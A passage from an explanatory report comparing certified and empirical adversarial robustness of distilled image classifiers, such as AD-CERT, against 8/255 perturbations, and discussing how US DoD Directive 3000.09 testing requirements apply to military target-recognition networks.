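| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The share of images on which no attack within the budget can succeed must lie between the certified figure and the AutoAttack figure. For the student at 8/255, those figures are less than one point apart. The teacher's certified figure is zero because the verifier ran on ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and finished none of them, so the zero does not show that the teacher is vulnerable.

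Distillation adds little to these accuracies. MTL-IBP, an earlier method that combines IBP with hard labels on attacked images, has certified accuracies of 64.41% and 35.41% at the two budgets, so the teacher's soft labels add 0.67 and 0.43 points. With 10,000 test images, gains that small could be partly due to chance. The choice of what to copy mattered more, since in a test with the same teacher and settings, copying the teacher's outputs gave 65.20% at 2/255, while an earlier method that copies internal features gave 59.80%. SortNet, a specialised network design, reached 40.39% at 8/255 without a teacher, well above AD-CERT.

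Provable robustness comes with much lower accuracy. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student classifies barely half of unaltered photographs correctly, while the ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained with RSLAD has 83.38% clean accuracy and 51.49% under AutoAttack. A developer has to choose between 36% robust accuracy that is proven and 51% that is not. The AD-CERT student and teacher also have the same seven-layer design, so nobody has yet shown that this kind of distillation can produce a certified network smaller than its teacher.

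A certificate also covers only perturbations within its stated budget. An added scatterer can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so a radar network certified for that budget would have no guarantee against it.

### What official rules ask for

The main US policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not to unarmed platforms, so it would not normally cover a recogniser on a scouting drone. The January 2023 version, which may since have been amended, requires rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic testing during development and operation. The tests must show that a system works as expected against adaptive opponents using practicable countermeasures. The directive does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy.

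A robust accuracy figure meets only a small part of that requirement. Testers can use it to compare how well networks resist a defined attack and to reject weak ones early, but not to judge how the whole system performs against an opponent who repaints a vehicle, covers it, adds reflecting objects or deploys decoys. Judging that requires sensor images of physically altered targets, taken from many angles, and a test team that knows the defence and adapts its methods to it.

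The 2023 version also requires new testing after changes to a system. Distillation from a new teacher, pruning, rounding to 8 bits and retraining on images from the front all produce a different network. AutoAttack is fast enough to run after each of these steps, and a sudden drop in accuracy under attack would reveal damage that might not show up in clean accuracy. Field trials are much slower, so it is hard to test every version realistically and still retrain frequently, which Ukrainian drone makers value.
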